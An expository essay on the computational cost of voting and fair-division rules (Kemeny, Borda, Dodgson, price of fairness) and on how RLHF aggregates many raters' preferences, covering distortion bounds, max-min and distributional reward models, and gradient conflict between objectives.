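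Suppose three friends rank the mountains first, the lake second and the sea third, while two others rank the lake first, the sea second and the mountains third. The lake gets 7 Borda points, the mountains 6 and the sea 2, so the Borda ranking is lake, mountains, sea, with 5 disagreements. The Kemeny ranking is mountains, lake, sea, with 4 disagreements, two with each of the friends who rank the lake first. Neither result is plainly more faithful. Three of the five friends prefer the mountains to the lake, but the other two rank the mountains last, and nobody ranks the lake last.

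The Borda count needs only addition, while the Kemeny rule must choose from 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible rankings of 20 options. *Voting schemes for which it can be difficult to tell who won* (Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick, 1989) proved that it is NP-hard to tell who has won under a voting rule that Lewis Carroll suggested. Peters (2026), in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, credits the same paper with proving that the Kemeny rule is NP-hard.

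Bartholdi and colleagues also argued that any fair voting scheme must sometimes require excessive computation. They must mean "fair" narrowly, since the Borda count is quick to compute. In 1978 Peyton Young and Arthur Levenglick had shown that the Kemeny rule is the only ranking rule that treats all options alike, respects majorities in a sense due to Condorcet, and, if two separate groups of voters would each reach the same ranking, keeps that ranking when the groups are combined. Anyone who insists on all three properties therefore has to use the Kemeny rule and accept the computation it requires.

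Majority cycles make the Kemeny rule hard to compute. As Peters explains, the rule is equivalent to choosing a ranking that minimises the total margin of the majorities it overrules. If the majorities form no cycle, a ranking can follow them all, and the problem is easy. In Condorcet's example with x, y and z, every ranking must overrule at least one majority. When many cycles interlock, it is NP-hard to find the set of majorities to overrule that has the smallest total margin. Conflict between majorities therefore does make this optimisation harder, even though no single voter's ranking contains any conflict.

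Two voters are an easy case for the Kemeny rule. Either voter's own ranking minimises the total disagreement, so the rule could adopt Ana's or Ben's. Researchers had known since 2001 that the problem is hard for four voters, but the case of three stayed open until July 2026. Peters settled it with a construction that an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, found and that he then simplified with the help of AI models.

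In practice, the number of options matters more than the number of voters. A computer can avoid listing every ranking by finding the best order for each subset of the options, starting with the smallest. Some option must come last in each subset, and the disagreements this causes don't depend on the order of the others, so the computer can reuse the best orders it found for smaller subsets. An ordinary computer can handle the million or so subsets of 20 options and the billion or so of 30, but not the roughly 10¹⁸ subsets of 60. *An Analysis of Rank Aggregation Algorithms* (2014) found exact Kemeny rankings with a method of this family, and cautions that NP-hardness may not reflect how hard real problems are. Some methods can also handle more options when the voters mostly agree.

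Approximate methods can handle larger problems. The Borda ranking never has more than five times the minimum number of disagreements, according to *What are the best systems?* (2022), a paper on comparing language-processing systems. The paper also cites a comparison in which the Borda count ran ten times faster than other approximations. Claire Kenyon-Mathieu and Warren Schudy showed in 2007 that polynomial-time methods can come within any chosen percentage of the minimum, although the running time grows steeply as the percentage shrinks.

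Random dictatorship, which adopts the ranking of a randomly drawn voter, has a better approximation guarantee than the Borda count. Its expected total number of disagreements is at most twice the minimum, because the number of disagreements between two voters is at most the sum of each voter's disagreements with the Kemeny ranking. Among the five friends, the draw leads to 4 disagreements with probability 3/5 and to 6 with probability 2/5, for an average of 4.8, against 5 for the Borda ranking. So a method can have a good approximation guarantee while using only one voter's ranking.

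### When the votes are numbers

The form of the votes can make the problem easier. In *Rules for Choosing Societal Tradeoffs*, Conitzer, Freeman and colleagues (2016) considered votes such as "using a gallon of petrol is as bad as creating two bags of rubbish". Each voter gives a rate like this for every pair of activities. The activities in their example are using petrol, creating rubbish and clearing forest.

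| | Gallons per plot | Bags per gallon | Bags per plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| First voter | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| Second voter | 300 | 1 | 300 |
| Third voter | 200 | 3 | 600 |
| Median | 200 | 2 | 300 |

Each voter's first two rates multiply to give the third, but the medians are inconsistent because 200 × 2 is 400 and the third median is 300. Conitzer and colleagues recommend the consistent rates whose logarithms have the smallest total difference from the logarithms of the voters' rates. Here, changing any one of the medians by a factor of 4/3, such as lowering 2 bags to 1.5, makes them consistent, and all three changes are equally good.

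Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so the task becomes a linear program that a computer can solve in polynomial time. The Kemeny rule also adds up disagreements, but it produces a ranking, which has to put one option above the other, whereas a rate can shift gradually from 2 to 1.5. Conitzer and colleagues also tried a simple method that adjusts one activity at a time as long as the total improves. In tests with up to 20 activities, it ran much faster and its results were indistinguishable from the exact ones, although they constructed a case in which it stops before reaching the optimum.

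The logarithms also made the rule fairer. When the rule adds up ordinary differences, it selects 1.5 bags per gallon, but measuring forest in much smaller units raises this to 2, even though nobody's opinion has changed. Differences between logarithms don't depend on the units. But voters must state exact rates, which Conitzer and colleagues concede may be hard. Rankings are easier to give, but they take more computation to combine.

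### Approximations as rules in their own right

An approximation to an exact method is a different rule, so the arguments for the original may not apply to it. For example, a division that maximises the Nash product is always efficient and envy-free up to one item, but a division that only comes close to the maximum may lack these properties. Envy-free up to one item means that if Ben prefers Ana's bundle to his own, removing some single item from hers would end his envy.

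A guarantee of 0.692 does not ensure either property. In the table of four items, shares of 12 and 2 have a geometric mean of 4.9. This is 70 per cent of the best possible mean, 7, so it meets the guarantee. But if Ana has the share worth 12, Ben will still envy her after she loses the item worth 5.

However, one can design approximations that keep the properties that matter. *Finding Fair and Efficient Allocations* (2017) presents a method whose result is always efficient and envy-free up to one item. The method also guarantees a geometric mean within a factor of about 1.45 of the best, or at least 0.692 of it. Its running time is polynomial as long as the values are not too large. Only the first four rows of the table are envy-free up to one item, so the method cannot return 12 and 2. Even the worst of these four rows reaches 96 per cent of the best geometric mean.

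When the items are small and everyone values them identically, any division that is envy-free up to one item nearly maximises the product. Yang and colleagues point out that the shares in such a division can't differ by more than the value of the most valuable item. So if no item is worth more than a tenth of an equal share, any such division between two people is within about 0.13 per cent of the best.

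An approximation can even improve on the voting rule it approximates. In 1876 Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll) suggested electing the option that needs the fewest changes to beat every other option by a majority, where a change swaps two neighbouring options in one voter's ranking. This number of changes is the option's Dodgson score. Under his rule, a winning option can lose because some voters rank it higher. In *Socially Desirable Approximations for Dodgson's Voting Rule*, Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues (2014) treat each approximation to the score as a voting rule in its own right. They designed one that avoids this flaw and approximates the score within a factor of 2, and proved that no rule without the flaw can do better. Their rule still takes exponential time, but they also found a polynomial-time version whose error factor grows only with the logarithm of the number of options.

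Every such approximation keeps an important property of the original: if some option beats every other by a majority, that option wins. It needs 0 swaps, and any multiple of 0 is still 0. Other properties require a large error factor. If near-copies of an option must never affect the result, the factor has to grow with the number of voters, which Caragiannis and colleagues consider impractical.

Covey and Homan (2008), in *Efficient, deterministic voting rules that approximate Dodgson and Young scores*, likewise describe their approximations as natural rules in themselves. *Dodgson's Rule Approximations and Absurdity* (2010) argues that two approximations are better for social choice than Dodgson's definition, partly because they are better at splitting ties. How much a group loses by using an approximation therefore depends on why it wanted the original rule. If it wanted the score itself,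 it loses a little. If it only wanted properties that the score happened to secure, it should check whether the approximation has them too.

### The price of fairness

Fairness can also reduce total value. *The Price of Fairness for Indivisible Goods* (Bei, Lu and colleagues, 2019) measures this loss. It first scales each person's values so that all the items together are worth the same to everyone. It then divides the highest total value of any division by the highest total value of any fair division. The price of fairness is the largest this ratio can be.

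Suppose Ana and Ben each spread 100 points over three items.

| Item | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Painting | 51 | 50 |
| Piano | 49 | 1 |
| Bicycle | 0 | 49 |

The sum is highest, at 149, if Ana takes the painting and the piano and Ben takes the bicycle. Ben then has the smallest share, 49, and the only way to raise it is to give him the piano as well, which leaves Ana with 51 and Ben with 50. This raises the smallest share by one point but lowers the total by 48, so the ratio of the highest total to the new one is 149/101, or 1.48. Bei and colleagues proved that when the smallest share is maximised for two people, the worst-case ratio is exactly 3/2, so this case is close to the worst possible. Maximising the Nash product, which multiplies the two shares, would keep the first division, because its product is 4,900 and the second division's is 2,550. The worst-case ratio for that rule with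 two people is between 27/23 and 5/4.

The price of fairness can be much higher in a large group. In one of Bei and colleagues' constructions, a hundred people divide a hundred items. Ten enthusiasts each value only their own separate set of ten items, at 1/10 per item, and the other ninety people value every item at 1/100. Giving the enthusiasts all the items they value yields a sum of 10. For the division to be envy-free up to one item, each of the other ninety must get at least one item. That leaves at most ten items for the enthusiasts, so the sum is at most 1.9 and the price, which is the ratio of the two sums, is more than 5.2. *Optimal Bounds on the Price of Fairness for Indivisible Goods* (Barman, Bhaskar and Shah, 2020) proves that the price of this standard grows no faster than the square root of the number of people, and gives efficient algorithms that achieve this bound.

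The price of fairness compares divisions by their sum, but a group that wants a fair division may reject that measure. In the division with the sum of 10, ninety people get nothing. *Egalitarian Price of Fairness for Indivisible Goods* (2024) instead measures the loss to the worst-off person. It finds that maximising another kind of welfare can often make that person's loss arbitrarily large, though maximising the Nash product for two people is an exception.

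The price of fairness doesn't measure how hard the fairest division is to compute. Ana and Ben can divide the painting, the piano and the bicycle in only eight ways, which they could check by hand, yet choosing the fairest one reduces the total value by nearly a third. When everyone has the same values, every division has the same total, so fairness doesn't reduce it, but finding the fairest division is NP-hard.

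### When computing cost is a good reason

The 2010 commenter wanted a group's utility function to represent its members however hard it is to maximise. But an agent can't act on an optimum it hasn't found, and the members may lose something while it searches. Suppose a food bank shares crates of fruit among shelters that all value them alike. Handing out the largest crates first takes a moment and loses at most 5.7 per cent of the best geometric mean. If the exact calculation took so long that 10 per cent of the fruit in every crate spoiled, the quick method would give a higher geometric mean.

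This justifies approximating the faithful objective but not replacing it with the sum, which would be just as quick to maximise but would allow one shelter to get all the fruit. The approximation should also not favour the same members every time. When the quick method leaves shares of 7 and 5, a coin toss can decide who gets which, which takes almost no computation.

Members may also prefer an easy rule because they can check the result. Anyone can recount a Borda score on paper. Peters notes that under the Kemeny rule it is hard even to decide whether a given ranking is optimal. An organiser ranking a hundred options could present a slightly worse ranking as the Kemeny ranking to suit a friend, and the voters might be unable to tell. A group that distrusts its organiser may therefore represent its members better with a rule that is less faithful in theory.

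One fairness standard in Chen and Hooker's survey requires a selection procedure to be right equally often about the people it selects from a minority and the people it selects from the majority. This standard leads to a difficult optimisation problem, and Chen and Hooker doubt that its advantages, if it has any, are worth the effort.

Finding the value system with the least internal conflict is itself NP-hard, so ease of computation is no reason to prefer Goetz's criterion. Suppose one value slightly supports all the others, some pairs of the others clash twice as strongly as that value supports them, and the remaining pairs are unrelated. The least conflicted system then contains the largest set of values in which no two clash, and finding such a set is another classic NP-hard problem.

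An agent can keep the members' function as its goal and shorten only the search, acting on the best option it has found in the time available. As its search methods improve, its choices will come closer to what the members want. If it had instead adopted a function that was easier to optimise, better methods would only help it maximise that function.

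## Training one AI model on many people's preferences

Developers who train chatbots on people's preferences usually adopt a function that is easy to optimise. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers fine-tune a language model on good examples, then show raters pairs of outputs and ask which they prefer. They use the answers to train a reward model, which scores every output, and then adjust the language model so that its outputs score higher. The reward model is the raters' combined value system. Developers normally pool all the choices and leave out who made which.

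### One score for every output

If the reward model gives outputs A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), it predicts that a rater will choose A with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

This is the logistic function of the difference in scores. It is ½ when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as A's score rises further above the other. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the pooled choices as well as possible.

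A single score per output is convenient in several ways. For a fixed list of outputs, the error is convex, like Armstrong's energy, so the best fit is easy to find. The scores can't form a cycle, even if the raters' majorities do. The trained model can also score new outputs without more input from the raters. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the original language model, and the ideal result then has a simple form. Each output's original probability is multiplied by e^(r/λ), where r is the output's score and λ is the strength of the penalty, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1.

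Two outputs are enough to show what the score can hide.

| Output | 60% of raters | 40% of raters | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.70 |

Suppose each rater chooses A with a probability equal to the logistic function of k times the difference between their scores for A and the alternative. A higher k means less noisy choices. If k is 30, the majority choose A 95 per cent of the time and the minority almost never do, so A wins 57 per cent of comparisons. If k is 1, the majority choose A 52 per cent of the time and the minority 27 per cent, so A wins only 42 per cent. The winner changes at a k of about 16, even though everyone's values stay the same.

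When k is small, the logistic curve is nearly straight over the relevant range, so the minority's strong preference moves the total much more than the majority's weak one. When k is large, both groups choose almost without error, so the total depends almost entirely on how many people are in each group.

Optimisation then magnifies the result. At k = 30 the reward model scores A 0.29 above B. If the original language model produced the two equally often and λ is 0.1, the trained model produces A 95 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent at k = 1.

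Pooling also gives less influence to people who choose carelessly. If k is 1 for the majority but 0.1 for the minority, A wins 50.5 per cent of comparisons. The minority care as much as before, but their preference barely shows in their choices. Pooled training therefore puts people on a common scale by treating consistency as strength of feeling.

### What the pooled scores rank

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that pooled training ranks outputs by their Borda count, which here means the average share of comparisons each output wins. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each output any score.

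At the best fit, the number of wins the model predicts for each output equals the number that output actually gets, because otherwise raising or lowering its score would improve the fit. An output with a higher score has more predicted wins, so it must have more actual wins too.

This makes the result depend on what else the raters compare. Suppose k is 30 and the raters also compare an output C, which the majority score at 0.2 and the minority at 0.5. A beats C in 60 per cent of comparisons, while B beats C almost every time. A now wins 59 per cent of its comparisons on average and B wins 71 per cent, so B gets the highest score. Adding C reverses the order of A and B, even though nobody ranks C first. In this example the change favours the output with the higher mean, but that is not always the case. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the learned order can differ from the order of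 the means even when a majority prefers the output with the higher mean in every pair.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrated this with a hypothetical chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for students from low-income families. RLHF therefore trains the chatbot to mention the grant less, which slightly helps most users but badly hurts the few who need it. They also warned that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, so they did not conclude that extreme preferences should always count in full.

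Pooled scores do rank outputs by their means if people's departures from the mean are independent across outputs and follow the same well-behaved distribution. A and B fail this condition because the people who dislike A are the ones who love B. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that when choices are noise-free, no deterministic method can always recover the order of the means from comparisons alone, no matter how many comparisons it has.

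The Borda count results from one particular training objective. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every objective for learning from preferences implicitly defines a collective decision rule, so developers choose a rule even if they don't mean to. Some alternatives add little complexity. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy showed that reweighting the usual objective can make the learned ranking respect both unanimous and majority preferences.

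### How much average utility pooling can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measured the damage using a ratio they call distortion. It is the worst-case value of the highest mean utility that any permitted behaviour could achieve, divided by the mean utility that the trained model achieves. They assumed that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, that everyone chooses by the logistic rule with the same k, and that there is no limit on the number of raters.

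Some loss is unavoidable. If each rater makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) × (1 + e^−k) / (1 − e^−k)

when there are many possible outputs. The case behind this result shows why. Let k be 30, and suppose 13 per cent of people score one special output at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 87 per cent score the special output at 0 and all the others at 0.01. The minority's certainty and the majority's faint preference then cancel out, and every comparison is a 50:50 split. The special output has a mean of 0.13, about 15 times that of any other, but nothing in the data distinguishes it. Asking each person several questions could help, because the same people would keep choosing the special output.

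Without a penalty or limit on how far the model can move, pooled training picks the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues proved that the Borda winner's distortion is at most the square of the formula above. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, proved that it is at most twice the formula, a tighter bound when k exceeds about 3.8.

| k | Best possible guarantee | Guarantee for the Borda winner |
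|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 30 | 15 | 30 |

Pooling people's choices loses little average utility when those choices are very noisy, but it can lose a lot when people choose consistently, because consistent choices show almost nothing about how much people care.

Limits on how far training can move the language model make the distortion worse. Suppose k is 10 and 999 people in a thousand score output c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0, while the remaining person scores b at 1 and both a and c at 0. The original model hardly ever produces c, and the limit prevents training from changing that, so the real choice is between a and b. Suppose also that c appears in the comparison data 2,000 times as often as either of them. The learned scores of a and b then depend almost entirely on how often they beat c. Output a beats c in 0.06 per cent of comparisons and b does so in 0.10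 per cent, because of the one person in a thousand. Pooled training therefore favours b, although a's mean score is a hundred times higher. Gölz and colleagues used a case of this kind to prove that the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with k.

Nash learning from human feedback avoids this problem. It looks for a mixture of outputs that no other permitted mixture would beat in a majority of comparisons, rather than scoring each output. In this case it favours a, which beats b 73 per cent of the time. Gölz and colleagues proved that its distortion never exceeds the lowest bound any method can guarantee, with or without the limit.

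The exponential result holds only when the comparison data look very different from the model's own outputs. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues focus on this mismatch and on RLHF with clipped rewards, which limit how extreme any one score can be. They call RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner" in their subtitle. Haghtalab co-wrote both papers, so the second is a refinement of the first rather than a reply from a rival group.

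These are worst cases. For A and B at k = 30, the ratio is 0.70/0.36, or about 1.9, far below 15. Nash learning does no better in this example, because A wins most comparisons with B. A low distortion also doesn't mean that everyone does well, because distortion measures only mean utility, and the 0-to-1 assumption has already fixed the scale.

### Separate scores for separate groups

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) presented one of the early alternatives to a single reward model, the max-min method. It trains several reward models, assigns each rater to the one that best predicts their choices, and retrains each model on the raters assigned to it. It repeats the assignment and retraining until the groups stop changing. At each step of training the language model, it finds the group with the lowest average reward and improves that group's reward.

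To show why this was needed, Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters with different tastes, and trained a single reward model on various mixtures of their preferences.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

At 10:1, accuracy for minority raters is below the 50 per cent that guessing would score. A developer who looked only at the average might not notice, because accuracy weighted by the number of people in each group is still 69 per cent, the same as at 1:1. The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same warning about pooled averages.

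The next test of the max-min method used Tulu2-7B, a small language model, with GPT-4 as the judge. For one pair of groups, the max-min model's answers beat the original model's 57.5 per cent of the time by the first group's standards and 60 per cent by the second's. With a single reward model trained on a 10:1 mixture of the groups, the figures were 55.1 and 45.1 per cent. But the max-min model had learned from evenly mixed groups, so the fairer comparison is with a single reward model trained on a 1:1 mixture, which gave 56 and 52 per cent. The test used only 50 prompts, so that difference is suggestive at best.

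Like Rawls's principle, max-min requires comparing levels of utility, which the raters' choices don't reveal. Adding 5 to all of one group's scores doesn't change the predictions of that group's choices, but it may stop the group from ever counting as the worst off.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose an alternative that doesn't require groups, a distributional reward model. It gives each output a range of possible scores, which is wide where raters disagree. They tested it on choices that some raters had made for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on both sets scored the harmful answer higher 25 per cent of the time. A distributional model that scored each answer by the bottom 1 per cent of its range did so 13 per cent of the time. It was 66 per cent accurate on helpfulness, compared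 with 68 per cent for the ordinary model.

The same caution would favour B over A, because B's lowest score is 0.5 and A's is 0. But the distributional model treats the ranges of different outputs as independent, so it can show that somebody dislikes an output but not that the same people lose every time.

Later methods try to soften max-min or reduce the computation it needs. *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2021) argues that under strict max-min, an agent with dozens of objectives might nearly always do nothing, because every action would make some objective worse. It therefore argues for a compromise that adds up all the objectives but counts losses more heavily than gains. *APPA* (2026) applies a similar idea to groups of people. It favours poorly served groups while rewards are unequal and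 returns to a plain average once they are nearly equal. According to *APPA*, learning may stall under strict max-min because each step discards the rewards of every group but one.

*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled, noise-free test in which learning the groups' preferences separately raised overall accuracy from 46.9 to 67.9 per cent. The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. In that setting, at least, the minority gained without reducing overall accuracy.

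If the system knows which group a user belongs to, it can avoid some compromises. Giving A to the 60 per cent and B to the 40 per cent produces a mean of 0.76, higher than either output achieves alone. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) developed a method that does this for overlapping groups, such as older people and coffee experts. They tested it on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, training it on one simulated comparison per person.

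| Method | Distortion for the worst-served group |
|---|---|
| Separate mixtures for groups | 1.08 |
| Every coffee equally often | 1.12 |
| Their method without groups | 1.25 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 |

The two methods that learned a single mixture for everyone raised average utility but left the worst-served group worse off than if the methods had learned nothing. A second test used ratings of six answers that a language model produced while playing various personas. In that test, the group method scored 1.07 and Nash learning scored 1.36.

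The work per comparison grows roughly in proportion to the number of groups times the number of outputs, so it is trivial for six groups and four coffees. Brodkey and colleagues didn't train a language model, which can produce far too many outputs to list. They also chose the coffee groups by judgement after looking at part of the data. Like separate agreements, the method can't help when everyone must accept one answer.

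The computation needed for training is harder to compare at the scale of language models. According to *The Sign Estimator* (2025), methods that learn a mixture of reward models or personalise the result need more computation or a different training process. The paper proposes to recover the population's average utility without a mixture. The case with the 13 per cent shows that this can't work for every population if each person answers only once. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, train a single model that takes the desired balance between objectives as part of its prompt, and concentrate the training on the balances on which it currently performs worst. They report the best range of trade-offs on most of their tasks, with the least training computation of the methods they compared. Their result shows that attention to the worst case can take little computation,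 but they tested balances between up to three objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, so it doesn't show that any group of people was better served.

### Gradients that point in opposing directions

Developers who keep several objectives must still combine them in every training step. An objective's gradient is a list of numbers, one for each of the model's adjustable parameters, that gives the direction in which a small step improves the objective fastest. Two gradients conflict if their dot product is negative, which means that a small step along either one makes the other objective worse. This differs from Goetz's internal conflict, which concerns what values recommend rather than how a model learns.

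Suppose a model has two parameters, and the gradients are (2, 0) for the first objective and (−1, 2) for the second. Their dot product is 2 × (−1) + 0 × 2 = −2, which is negative, so they conflict. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a method that protects one objective, in that case safety, by subtracting from the other gradient the part that opposes the protected objective's gradient. If the first objective is protected, the second gradient becomes (0, 2), and the combined step is (2, 2).

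| Step | Gain for first objective | Gain for second objective |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum: (1, 2) | 2 | 3 |
| First objective protected: (2, 2) | 4 | 2 |
| Second objective protected: (0.6, 2.8) | 1.2 | 5 |

The gains are the dot products of each step with the original gradients. The plain sum already improves both objectives despite the conflict. Protecting one objective mostly shifts progress towards it, as changing the weights also does. The step (2, 2) equals the second gradient plus 1.5 times the first. With two objectives, this kind of gradient surgery is always equivalent to a weighted sum whose weights change during training.

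That may help explain why plain weighted sums have been hard to beat. In 2022, teams led by Vitaly Kurin and Derrick Xin separately compared them with specialised methods on tasks including image recognition and translation. Both found that a well-tuned weighted sum did about as well. Neither team was combining people's preferences, and some recent work on language models favours specialised methods. *A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective* (2026) argues that plain sums let user preferences interfere with basic abilities such as accuracy. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) adapts an existing conflict-reducing method, CAGrad, but limits the size of its corrections because they can destabilise the training of large models. Even so, *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) reports that most studies in this area still reduce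 several rewards to one score.

One reason is the computation and memory required. A method that balances gradients may need a separate backward pass, the calculation that produces a gradient, for every objective. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (2025) describes such methods as too demanding for large models, and cites one whose computation grows with the number of parameters times the square of the number of objectives. For two objectives and 7 billion parameters, that is about 28 billion multiplications, which is small compared with the rest of a training step. Memory is probably the greater burden, since each gradient takes 14 gigabytes at two bytes per number.

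Less conflict between gradients doesn't mean fairer treatment of people. Suppose a single setting x, between 0 and 1, determines how a model behaves. The majority's utility is 1 − x² and the minority's is 1 − (1 − x)². At x = 0, the majority gets 1 and the minority gets 0. The majority has nothing left to gain, so its gradient is 0 and doesn't conflict with the minority's. At x = ½, each group gets 0.75, but the gradients are −1 and 1, which point in opposite directions. Conflict is greatest at this even compromise because either group can gain more only if the other loses.

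A pooled reward model goes further and hides the conflict. It has only one gradient, so developers can't tell from the training step that the minority's preferences were outvoted when the scores were fitted. They have to check the results for each group. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) calls a reward model fair if it performs about equally well for every group. By that test, Chakraborty and colleagues' 1:1 mixture comes close and their 10:1 mixture fails badly. But a developer could also pass the test by making the model worse for the majority until accuracy was 42 per cent for everyone, so the level of accuracy matters as well as the gap between groups.
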